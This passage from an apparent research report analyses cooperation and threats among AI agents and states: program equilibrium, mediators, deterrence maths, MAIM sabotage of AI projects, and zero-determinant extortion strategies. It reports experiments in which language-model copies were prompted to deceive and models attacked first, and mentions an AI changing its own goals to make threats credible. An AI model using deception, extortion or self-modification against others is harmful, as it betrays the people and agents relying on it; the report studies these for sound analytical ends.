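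DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. Equilibria can support any feasible payoffs that give each player, given its private information, at least what it would get if the others punished it. These include every efficient outcome, where nobody could gain without someone else losing. The players who punish a deviator share their information with one another but withhold it from the deviator. The theorem assumes that players can refuse to disclose information but cannot fake it.

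Their program version treats "disclose and do as agreed" the way Oesterheld's program treats cooperation. Because their program sometimes cooperates unconditionally, an agent can gain by deviating, but with ε = 0.05 the gain is at most about 11 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

### Delegating to a mediator

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz (2009) studied a mediator that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it. The players do not need to read each other's programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it. If only one does, it defects for that player. It cannot fine anyone or control a player who does not delegate.

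Row can delegate, cooperate on its own, or defect on its own, and so can Column. Row's payoffs are as follows.

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates on its own | Column defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Row cooperates on its own** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row defects on its own** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

For Row, delegating is better than cooperating alone, whatever Column does. Compared with defecting alone, it gives Row a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if Column delegates, and the same payoff otherwise. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better. The same holds for Column, so neither player has to predict what the other will do.

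Both players defecting without delegating is still an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone gains nothing. But neither player has a reason to prefer it, since delegating would not leave them worse off.

The mediator has to be trustworthy, and its rule has to be fair. Suppose that when both players delegate, the mediator always cooperates for Row but cooperates for Column only 60 per cent of the time. Row's payoff in the top left cell falls from 2 to 1.2, and Column's rises to 2.4. Delegating is still weakly dominant for Row, because 1.2 is more than 1. Whoever writes the mediator's rule can give one side most of the gain from cooperation.

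A mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates to it is also fragile in a large group, because if even one agent refuses, it defects on behalf of all the others. A later section reports how well mediators worked among language models.

### Language models that write and read strategies

Language models can read code that wasn't written to be easy to analyse. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* with 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

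The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right on 87.6 per cent of the original programs. It was right on 84.2 per cent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising well-known strategies by name. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original programs from 78.4 to 85.1 per cent, and Mistral Small's from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. Always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time, so the lower scores are poor. The programs were not written to mislead a reader, and predicting how a program treats a constant cooperator is easier than predicting how it treats another program that reads code.

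The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. Before writing a new program, a copy saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Its program could also read the opponent's current code. The prompts told some copies simply to maximise their score, others to maximise it cooperatively, and others to use deception where it helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

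Models of all three types generally scored highest against cooperative partners. The selfish and deceptive models moderately exploited the cooperative ones, but the deceptive models did not substantially outscore their opponents. A further simulation used the average scores to model a population in which more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, the selfish models took over.

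These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium, because the games were repeated. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to rely on the history of play, much like Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Such strategies can sustain cooperation without access to code. A better test would be a single round in which the programs can base their choices only on each other's code.

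*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes a narrower test in which two o4-mini agents took turns writing the best program they could against the other's current program, using the scores and any error messages to revise it. They quickly found the best outcome in three small coordination games. In one, each player gets 11 points if they choose the best pair of moves, but each can lose 30 if their moves don't match. In a harder game of gathering food on a grid, performance was unstable and got worse in the later steps.

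The players in these games had the same interests, so neither was tempted to defect. The models read the opponent's code while writing their programs, but the finished programs did not. The study therefore shows that models can adapt to code they are given, but it does not test conditional commitment.

Glass comes closer to a test, although he uses strategies written in plain language instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass entered nine strategies, and each played both roles against every strategy, including itself. "Share if and only if the recipient would share with me" scored highest, with 59.1. "Always share" scored 48.1, and "always take" came last with 40.4.

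When two copies of the winning strategy meet, its text allows both to share or both to take. The judging model chose sharing, and Glass attributes that choice to the judge, not the strategy. Two other models each agreed with at least 78 of the first judge's 81 decisions. But the ranking depends on the nine strategies Glass chose, and the judge guaranteed that each player would act on its published text.

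### Proving which code runs

Real agents lack this guarantee. As the previous section mentioned, it is difficult to prove which program an AI system runs, and DiGiovanni and Clifton name this as an obstacle to their own proposal too.

Suppose that Row can replace its program with one that looks the same to Column but makes whatever move Row chooses. If the two original programs would have cooperated, Row can substitute one that defects. Column's program still cooperates, so Row gets 3. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both players can make such undetectable changes, equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs can produce only the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only pure equilibrium is mutual defection.

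Partial information can still help agents cooperate. In one set of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged as more successful programs spread.

Secure hardware offers a partial solution. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which code it is running, through a procedure called remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a slowdown of no more than 7 per cent on recent Nvidia chips, whereas the cryptographic proofs made GPT-2 at least ten times slower. But attackers have extracted information from such environments by observing timing and memory use, and Schlegel and Sun note that agents may be able to modify their code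 after an inspection.

Sharing code may also reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a setup that would address this, in which agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but cannot act outside the box. They report only what the commitments require, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on information that another agent's commitment withholds.

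Attestation can confirm which neural network is running, but not what the network will do. To predict that, the other party would still have to simulate the network, and it would have to behave the same way in the simulation as it does when deployed. The hardware also has to control the action that matters, because the program's output doesn't commit an operator who can ignore it and act independently.

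## Deterrence by threat of punishment

Agents that cannot read each other's programs can still discourage defection by threatening to punish it. The punishment has to outweigh what the target would gain by defecting, and the target has to believe the threat.

### When a threat deters

Suppose an act would gain the target G, the punishment would cost it L, and the target believes that punishment will follow with probability p. On average the act is worth G − pL, so the threat deters a target that cares only about its average payoff if

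pL > G.

If the target would gain 10 from the act and lose 40 from the punishment, it holds back when it thinks the chance of punishment is above one in four. The target relies on its own estimate of that chance, so whether a threat works depends on whether the target believes it, not on whether it is sincere.

The punisher has to notice the act and then carry out the threat. If it notices half of all violations and punishes 40 per cent of those, the probability of punishment, p, is 20 per cent, and the loss from punishment must be more than five times the gain from the act to deter it.

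A larger punishment can make a weaker threat, because heavy punishments tend to harm the punisher more too, which makes the punisher less likely to carry them out. Doubling the punishment weakens the threat if the probability of carrying it out falls by more than half. A state that could answer a border incursion only with nuclear war would be threatening an enormous punishment, but the probability of carrying it out would be close to zero.

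A defender can also deter an act by making it less likely to succeed, which is called deterrence by denial. A bank vault deters robbery this way, whereas a prison sentence deters it by punishment. If an attempt costs K and succeeds with probability s, the target holds back when K + pL > sG. Denial lowers s, and punishment raises pL. Without a threat of punishment, s has to be below K/G, so if success is worth 100 times the cost of trying, the defender must make more than 99 in 100 attempts fail.

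### How repetition makes punishment credible

A threat that would be empty in a single encounter can be credible if the players will meet again, because carrying it out can then be in the punisher's interest. Suppose each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is followed by another with probability δ. Column plays a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until Row defects and always defecting after that.

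If Row always cooperates, it expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − δ). If Row defects now, it gets 3 in this round and at most 1 in each later round, so it expects 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

If Row defects, it gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. When δ is 1/2, the expected number of later rounds is one, so the gain equals the expected loss.

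Column's threat is credible because, once each player expects the other to defect forever, neither can do better than defect too. It is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger when δ is at least 1/2.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, punishes much less than grim trigger. An opponent who defects every other round gets 3, then 0, then 3 again, for a total of 3/(1 − δ²). Cooperating throughout gives 2/(1 − δ), which is at least as much when 2(1 + δ) ≥ 3, so δ must again be at least 1/2. An opponent who always defects gets the same total against tit-for-tat as against grim trigger, so deterring that plan also requires δ ≥ 1/2. The two strategies have the same bound only because of the payoffs chosen here. If defecting against a cooperator gave 3.5 instead of 3, grim trigger would need a δ of at least 0.6 and tit-for-tat a δ of at least 0.75.

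Tit-for-tat's threat is also less credible than it looks. Suppose Row defects once against Column and both follow tit-for-tat afterwards. They then take turns defecting, and Column's payoffs alternate between 3 and 0, starting with 3. If Column ignored the defection and kept cooperating, it would get 2 in every round, which is better when δ is above 1/2. In that range, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium strategy but not a subgame-perfect one.

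These calculations hold only if players recognise each other when they meet again. If δ is 0.9 but an AI system has an even chance of returning under a new name with no history, the chance of another round in which its partner can punish it is 0.45, and cooperation breaks down.

A known last round also removes the threat. Both players defect in that round because no later punishment is possible. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change this, they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

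### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem for repeated games states that if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra technical condition. The theorem resembles Tennenholtz's result for programs that read each other, but here players enforce the outcome by threatening to retaliate in later rounds.

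In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem covers equal cooperation and much less equal arrangements, such as the earlier split of 1.2 for Row and 2.4 for Column. A public lottery before each round could produce this split on average by giving Column a 40 per cent chance of being allowed to defect, while Row must always cooperate. If either player breaks the rule, both defect from then on. Row could gain 1 by breaking it but would then lose an average of 0.2 in every later round, so Row complies when δ is at least 5/6.

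The theorem therefore shows that self-interested players can cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, because defecting in every round is an equilibrium for any δ. A later section describes strategies that use retaliation to extort an opponent.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Players sometimes defect by accident, or mistake cooperation for defection. Under grim trigger, a single error ends cooperation for good. If each player makes an error in 1% of moves, cooperation ends after about 50 rounds on average. Grim trigger did badly in computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even without such errors.

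If Row and Column both play tit-for-tat and Row defects by accident, Column retaliates in the next round, Row retaliates for that in the round after, and so on. Each then averages 1.5 per round instead of 2. Another error may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. In a very long game with rare errors, the players spend about a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half taking turns to defect, and a quarter both defecting. Their average payoff is 1.5 however rare the errors are, because when errors are rarer, cooperation breaks down less often but also takes longer to restore.

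Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by forgiving each defection with some probability g. If g is too high, defecting becomes profitable. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating against a defector. In a long game, the highest safe value of g is the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

The first expression is the limit on forgiveness against an opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperation, and the second is the limit against one who always defects. With T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, both equal 1/2, so a player can forgive up to half of all defections.

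In a shorter game, the limit is 1 − 1/(2δ), which is about 0.44 when δ is 0.9 and zero when δ is 1/2. A player who forgives with probability 0.4 keeps most of the deterrent, and an accidental defection then leads to only 1.5 retaliations on average. The opponent must not be able to predict which defections will go unpunished, or it will defect then.

### Leaving something to chance

Repetition cannot make a threat credible if carrying it out would destroy both sides. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself. Kluth's opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* recalls Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, because both would burn, but either can make an accidental fire more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance",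 and using such threats is known as brinkmanship.

The payoffs from Chicken show why a limited risk is easier to threaten. Suppose Column will keep going for a while if Row refuses to swerve, with a 6 per cent chance of a crash before Column gives way. If Row refuses, it gets 5 with probability 0.94 and −100 with probability 0.06, an average of −1.3. Swerving gives it −1, which is better, so it swerves.

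Column loses less if this limited threat fails. If Row refuses, Column's average payoff is −6.94, compared with −1 for swerving at once and −100 for a certain crash. The limited threat is worth making if Column thinks Row is at least about 50 per cent likely to yield, while threatening a certain crash makes sense only if Column is more than 94 per cent sure that Row will yield.

The threat is believable only if the danger is partly outside Column's control, since Column would prefer to stop before any crash. This lack of control also makes brinkmanship dangerous to repeat. If Row refused in ten confrontations, the probability of at least one crash would be about 46 per cent. If both drivers use the same tactic, the one willing to accept more risk wins, unless they crash first.

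Kluth thinks the game of Chicken describes the race to build advanced AI better than a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma does, because the competitors may lose control and a crash could mean extinction. The comparison captures the danger, but a company in the race may be creating risk as a by-product. Brinkmanship means creating risk to win a concession, and it requires being able to reduce that risk once the other side concedes.

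### Threats in the laboratory

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), an unfinished working draft, tests whether people carry out threats that cost them money. The first player could share $20 in a way that favoured the second, or grab an extra $10. In one version, sharing gave the first player $9 and the second $11, while grabbing gave the first $19 and the second $1. After a grab, the second player could accept the split or punish the first by reducing both payoffs to zero. Punishing cost the second player between $1 and $5, depending on the version.

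The experiment had 294 participants, who played 20 rounds each with changing partners. In half of the 16 sessions, the second player could send a written message. In some games the message came before the first player's choice, and in others only after the first player had started to grab but could still back down.

Messages raised the rate of sharing from 40.8 to 58.2 per cent. Just over half of the messages contained a threat to punish. In the simpler game, first players shared 65.8 per cent of the time after a threat and 46.4 per cent of the time after other messages. When first players grabbed instead, second players who had made a threat punished them 43.1 per cent of the time, and those who had sent other messages did so 17.6 per cent of the time.

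People punished about 30 per cent of grabs whether or not messages were allowed. Punishment was more common after threats than after other messages, but people who already intended to punish may have been more likely to threaten. The researchers still found more punishment after threats when they compared rounds played by the same person, so the difference does not come entirely from some people being more punitive than others. However, a person may have threatened in the rounds in which they were angriest.

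Dufwenberg and colleagues explain the results through frustration. In their model, a player who gets less than expected becomes willing to pay to hurt whoever caused the disappointment. Someone who makes a threat and expects to be obeyed is more disappointed by a grab, and so more willing to punish it. A threat can therefore become credible by raising the threatener's own expectations.

First players seem to have overestimated how likely second players were to carry out their threats. When messages were possible in the simpler game, first players put the chance of punishment at 60 per cent on average, while second players reported a 45 per cent chance that they would punish. Without messages, the two figures were close, at 41 and 38 per cent. A first player interested only in money should share if the chance of punishment is above 53 per cent in the version where punishment costs $1, or above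 67 per cent where it costs $5. Some first players may therefore have shared because they overestimated the chance of punishment.

Even so, people carried out threats more often in this experiment than in the hold-up experiment described earlier, and they made far more threats (709). *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) had already described the same sessions, however, so the data are not new. That draft also cites an Ultimatum Game experiment by Croson and colleagues, in which people who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were more likely to reject offers that were still low.

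### Language models in an attack-or-wait game

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models choose between attacking and doing nothing in each of up to ten rounds. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The best outcome for a model was attacking alone, the second best was mutual restraint, the third was mutual attack, and the worst was being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games against copies of themselves in each of four conditions. Only one condition told the models how many rounds there would be.

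| | Games that ended in an attack | Of these, in the first round | Share of agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two agents** | 52 of 80 | 51 | 49% |
| **Three agents** | 65 of 80 | 59 | 62% |
| **Two agents, known to last ten rounds** | 80 of 80 | 60 | 83% |
| **Two agents, with public messages** | 34 of 80 | 33 | 26% |

Knowing when the game would end had the strongest effect. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent game, but when it knew there would be ten rounds, all 20 of its games ended in an attack. In their written reasoning, the models often worked backwards from the last round, and three-quarters of the attacks in this condition came in the first round. This matches the theory of repeated games, and it may also reflect the models' familiarity with textbook examples, since they were given the standard conditions for reasoning backwards.

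With three agents, the chance that at least one attacks would rise even if each behaved as before. But individual agents also became more aggressive, as the last column of the table shows.

The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Nearly all the difference between the two conditions appeared in the first round, before the agents could read any messages, so the prospect of communicating must have made the models less aggressive. In games that continued, some agents used messages to try to establish rules. For example, one GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round in advance.

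The experiment provides little evidence about deterrence by punishment because an attack ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate. An attacker did lose the benefit of further peaceful rounds, which might have discouraged it. But the models received only a ranking of the outcomes, so we cannot calculate how large this loss was or what δ would have made restraint worthwhile. A better test would let the victim retaliate, and would vary how much retaliation hurt the attacker.

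Across all conditions, 96 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 33 per cent of Sonnet's. Chupilkin presents the experiment mainly as a demonstration of a method and does not claim that states would behave the same way.

### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied deterrence to competition between states. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that could give its owner lasting dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could still retaliate.

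*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and defends it against critics. A state with sole control of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly all mental tasks) could overpower its rivals and perhaps neutralise their nuclear weapons. Rivals would not trust its promise to use this power peacefully, and even its allies would worry that it might lose control of the system. The most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

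Such a project would also be easy to damage. Its data centres would be too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Security at most AI laboratories is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Protecting all of this would take time and effort, and a competitor could get ahead in the meantime.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly suggests that threats of sabotage may become the default if sabotage is easy enough. States could start with cyberattacks or tampering with models, then move on to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. They might also avoid provocative projects, so that nobody has to carry out a threat. To keep such conflict under control, the MAIM proposal recommends telling rivals in advance how a response would escalate, placing data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections.

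Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage would come before the rival finished its project, so MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. But its more severe responses include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be punishment.

**Detection.** A state has to know when a rival is close to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres may not reveal this, because progress also comes from better algorithms. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost relatively little to develop. Work spread across many laboratories is harder to watch, and a sudden advance might be over before spies could report it. Spying could also raise tensions, especially if the spies stole the rival's methods.

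Errors in either direction could be disastrous. A state might miss a real breakthrough, or it might attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. If a state regards domination by a rival as 100 times worse than the conflict an attack would cause, it has reason to attack once it thinks domination is more than 1 per cent likely. A rival that expects to be attacked has a reason to strike first.

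Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The first reply is fair, but it shows only that MAIM did not create the problem. Inspections would have to be in place before they could make the threat reliable.

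**Red lines.** A rival also needs to know what will provoke sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the response follows a clear event, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that AI research is being automated gradually, so a rival can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can improve considerably after its main training. The essay also argues that using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections is circular, since a state may need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

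Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research by a huge number of systems is a usable red line. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. However, a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid is sudden and visible. Vague thresholds seem less useful against gradual AI progress, where each step looks much like the one before.

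MIRI would move the red line to an earlier stage that is easier to monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. States could then detect violations sooner, but they would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. Developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved copy of the model after an attack. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy equipment, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

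A delay may be too weak a deterrent when the prize is so large. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts is certain to lose its programme, whereas one that continues loses it only if the sabotage works. Continuing therefore looks better unless the sabotage attempt itself would do the state great harm.

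Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if a rival refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend resources on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. These are benefits, but a threat that only slows a rival has not deterred it. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that, in practice, no state would continue at all costs in the face of such a response. Leaders may be too cautious to risk losing a huge investment to sabotage, though MIRI notes that fear of losing the race could make them more willing to take risks.

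**Escalation.** If denial is not enough, a state may have to threaten wider punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Such threats again raise the problem of credibility, because carrying them out could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

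Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence because they consider a bid for total dominance the original act of coercion. They argue that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects anyway, and that agreed procedures would make such attacks less chaotic. Their case is stronger as a plan for managing sabotage that is already likely than as a reason to expect sabotage to prevent superintelligence.

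Some later proposals try to make winning the race less important. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller seek to deter conflict by making American AI development more resilient. They are concerned about the belief that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If a state could withstand a rival's lead, the rival would gain less from racing, and the state would have less reason to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

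In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who defects in the race to superintelligence should lose more than they gained. The agreement would also set out how a future superintelligence should remedy the defection that created it. But a penalty of twice the gain deters a defector only if the defector thinks the chance of punishment is above one half. A state that expected to control the superintelligence would probably think the chance was much lower.

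## Telling threatening agents from cooperative ones

An agent can use punishment to protect cooperation or to take more than its share. To respond sensibly, other agents have to work out which it is doing, and for that they need a clear idea of what a threat is.

### The baseline problem

A threat would leave the other party worse off than some baseline situation, and an offer would leave it better off, so telling them apart requires a baseline. The philosopher Robert Nozick set out this difficulty in his 1969 article "Coercion". Kiener's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Coercion*, explains that Nozick used two baselines: what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen.

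Comparing a proposal with what normally happens usually gives the same verdict as comparing it with what ought to happen. A robber who says "your money or your life" proposes to leave the victim worse off by either standard. But Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the one without beatings, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

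The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as the baseline. A 2026 course handout, *Coercion*, recounts his example of a merchant who raises his prices. Customers are worse off than they expected to be, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. The moral baseline has a different weakness, since people in a dispute often disagree about what they owe each other.

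A more practical test is whether the agent would still do the harm if it did not expect you to respond. If it would, it is giving what Schelling called a warning. If it would not, it is making a threat, because the harm is meant to change your behaviour.

A ransom demand is a threat, because the kidnapper gains nothing by killing a hostage nobody will pay for. He would not have taken a hostage if he had expected nobody to pay, so the demand is still a threat even if he describes releasing an existing captive as an offer. The test has to cover the whole plan, including any step that created the danger.

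Suppose a plaintiff has a 60 per cent chance of winning 100 in a lawsuit, and a trial would cost him 20. Suing would gain him 40 on average, so he would do it even if the defendant would never settle, and announcing it is a warning. If his chance of winning is 10 per cent, suing would lose him 10 on average. He would then sue only to extract a settlement, so announcing it is a threat.

A boycott of a company can be a warning from some participants and a threat from others. Some customers stop buying because they no longer want to support the company, and they would do so whether or not it changed its policy. Others would like to keep buying and stay away only to force a change.

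Workers who strike for a raise would normally rather be paid than stay at home, so the strike is a threat. Whether it is also extortion depends on the baseline, which is what the workers could fairly expect without striking. The employer may set the baseline at the present wage, while the union sets it at a larger share of the profits. The test cannot settle whether the strike is extortion, because the two sides disagree about the baseline.

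*Coercion* (2026), another handout from the same course, describes a case it calls disputed. An employer would truly prefer to close the business if the workers elected a union, and says so to influence the vote. By the test above this is a warning, because only the announcement is strategic and the employer would close after a union win even without announcing it first.

An agent can also arrange matters so that it will want to carry out the harm. Schelling's house buyer did this with his bet, and an AI system might do it by changing its own goals. The test would then give the wrong answer if applied only to the final act, so one has to ask whether the agent would have made the arrangement if it had expected no response.

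Even a correct answer does not separate extortion from deterrence. A shop may spend $500 prosecuting someone who stole a $20 shirt, which makes sense only if it discourages other thieves. The shop is making a threat, but the threat protects ordinary trade. It therefore helps to also ask whether full compliance gives you what mutual cooperation would have given you, or less.

### Extortion that resembles retaliation

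In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is threatening or cooperative. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called strategies that do this "zero-determinant" because the proof sets a determinant to zero.

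Each strategy in the table below looks only at the previous round. The numbers give the probability that the player using it cooperates next.

| Previous round | Extortioner | Tit-for-tat | Generous player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| **It cooperated, the other defected** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **It defected, the other cooperated** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

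With the payoffs used in this report, a player can get 1 per round by always defecting. The extortioner plays so that its payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does.

A short calculation shows why. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of rounds in which both cooperate, only the extortioner cooperates, only the other player cooperates, and both defect. In a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation is practically the same whether or not one leaves out the first round. The rate over all rounds is a + b, and the rate that the strategy produces in the following rounds is 0.8a + 0.3b + 0.5c. Setting these equal gives

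0.5c = 0.2a + 0.7b.

The extortioner's surplus over 1 is a − b + 2c, and the other player's is a + 2b − c. Subtracting three times the second from the first leaves

−2a − 7b + 5c = 10(0.5c − 0.2a − 0.7b) = 0.

The relation holds however the other player chooses its moves, even if that player has a longer memory or a cleverer strategy.

If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 5/7 of the rounds. The victim then averages 10/7 per round (about 1.43), and the extortioner averages 16/7 (about 2.29). The victim would get only 1 by always defecting, so it does better by giving in, although mutual cooperation would give it 2.

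Press and Dyson call the ratio of the surpluses the extortion factor. Raising it makes the extortioner better off against a victim that cooperates fully, but gives the victim less reason to cooperate. With a factor of 10, the victim's payoff falls to about 1.14. The extortioner's average payoff stays below 2.5 however large the factor is. Two extortioners playing each other end up defecting in every round, because each would need a surplus three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero.

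Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a factor of 1. Like the extortioner, it tends to reward cooperation and punish defection, and it is never the first to cooperate after both players have defected. The generous player in the last column does the opposite of extorting. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) describes this class, in which either both players get the payoff for mutual cooperation or the generous one gets less than its partner. Here, the generous player's payoff falls below 2 by three times as much as its partner's does.

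These results are for very long games. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2017) finds that when a game may end after any round, this kind of extortion is possible only if the chance of another round, δ, is high enough. For a factor of three and the payoffs used here, δ has to be at least 5/7, and the extortioner has to defect in the first round.

### How people respond to extortion

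Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 German biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. Two of the programs extorted, one strongly and one mildly, and two were generous. The students were not told what kind of opponent they faced or how long the game would last. Against any of the four programs, a student would have earned most by cooperating in every round.

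The two extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, averaging €0.192 and €0.208 per round, but less than the two generous programs, which averaged €0.235 and €0.237. Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program did not cooperate at all, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

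A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this reduced cooperation as a form of punishment. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

The students may not have recognised the extortion, though. They cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected. The extortionate programs opened with a defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, while the generous ones opened by cooperating and sometimes broke out of mutual defection. People who copied the program's last move would therefore have cooperated less with the extortioners, even without recognising their strategy. Hilbe and colleagues themselves note that no single selfish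 move is enough to identify an extortioner.

Other experiments suggest that extortion is profitable when the extortioner has some further advantage. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones until the experimenters added a bonus of €10. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power because they could have a partner replaced. Those who extorted earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. What an agent could do to you therefore matters, as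 well as how it has behaved so far.

### Questions to ask about a possible threatener

In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system, how, and why. The same approach helps with an agent that may be making threats:

- What can it do? This includes how much harm it could cause, whether it could act before anyone stopped it, and whether the target could leave or find another partner.
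- What does it gain if the target complies? The gain may include concessions from others who are watching, so a small demand can be worth a costly fight.
- What would carrying out the threat cost it, or would it gain by doing the harm anyway?
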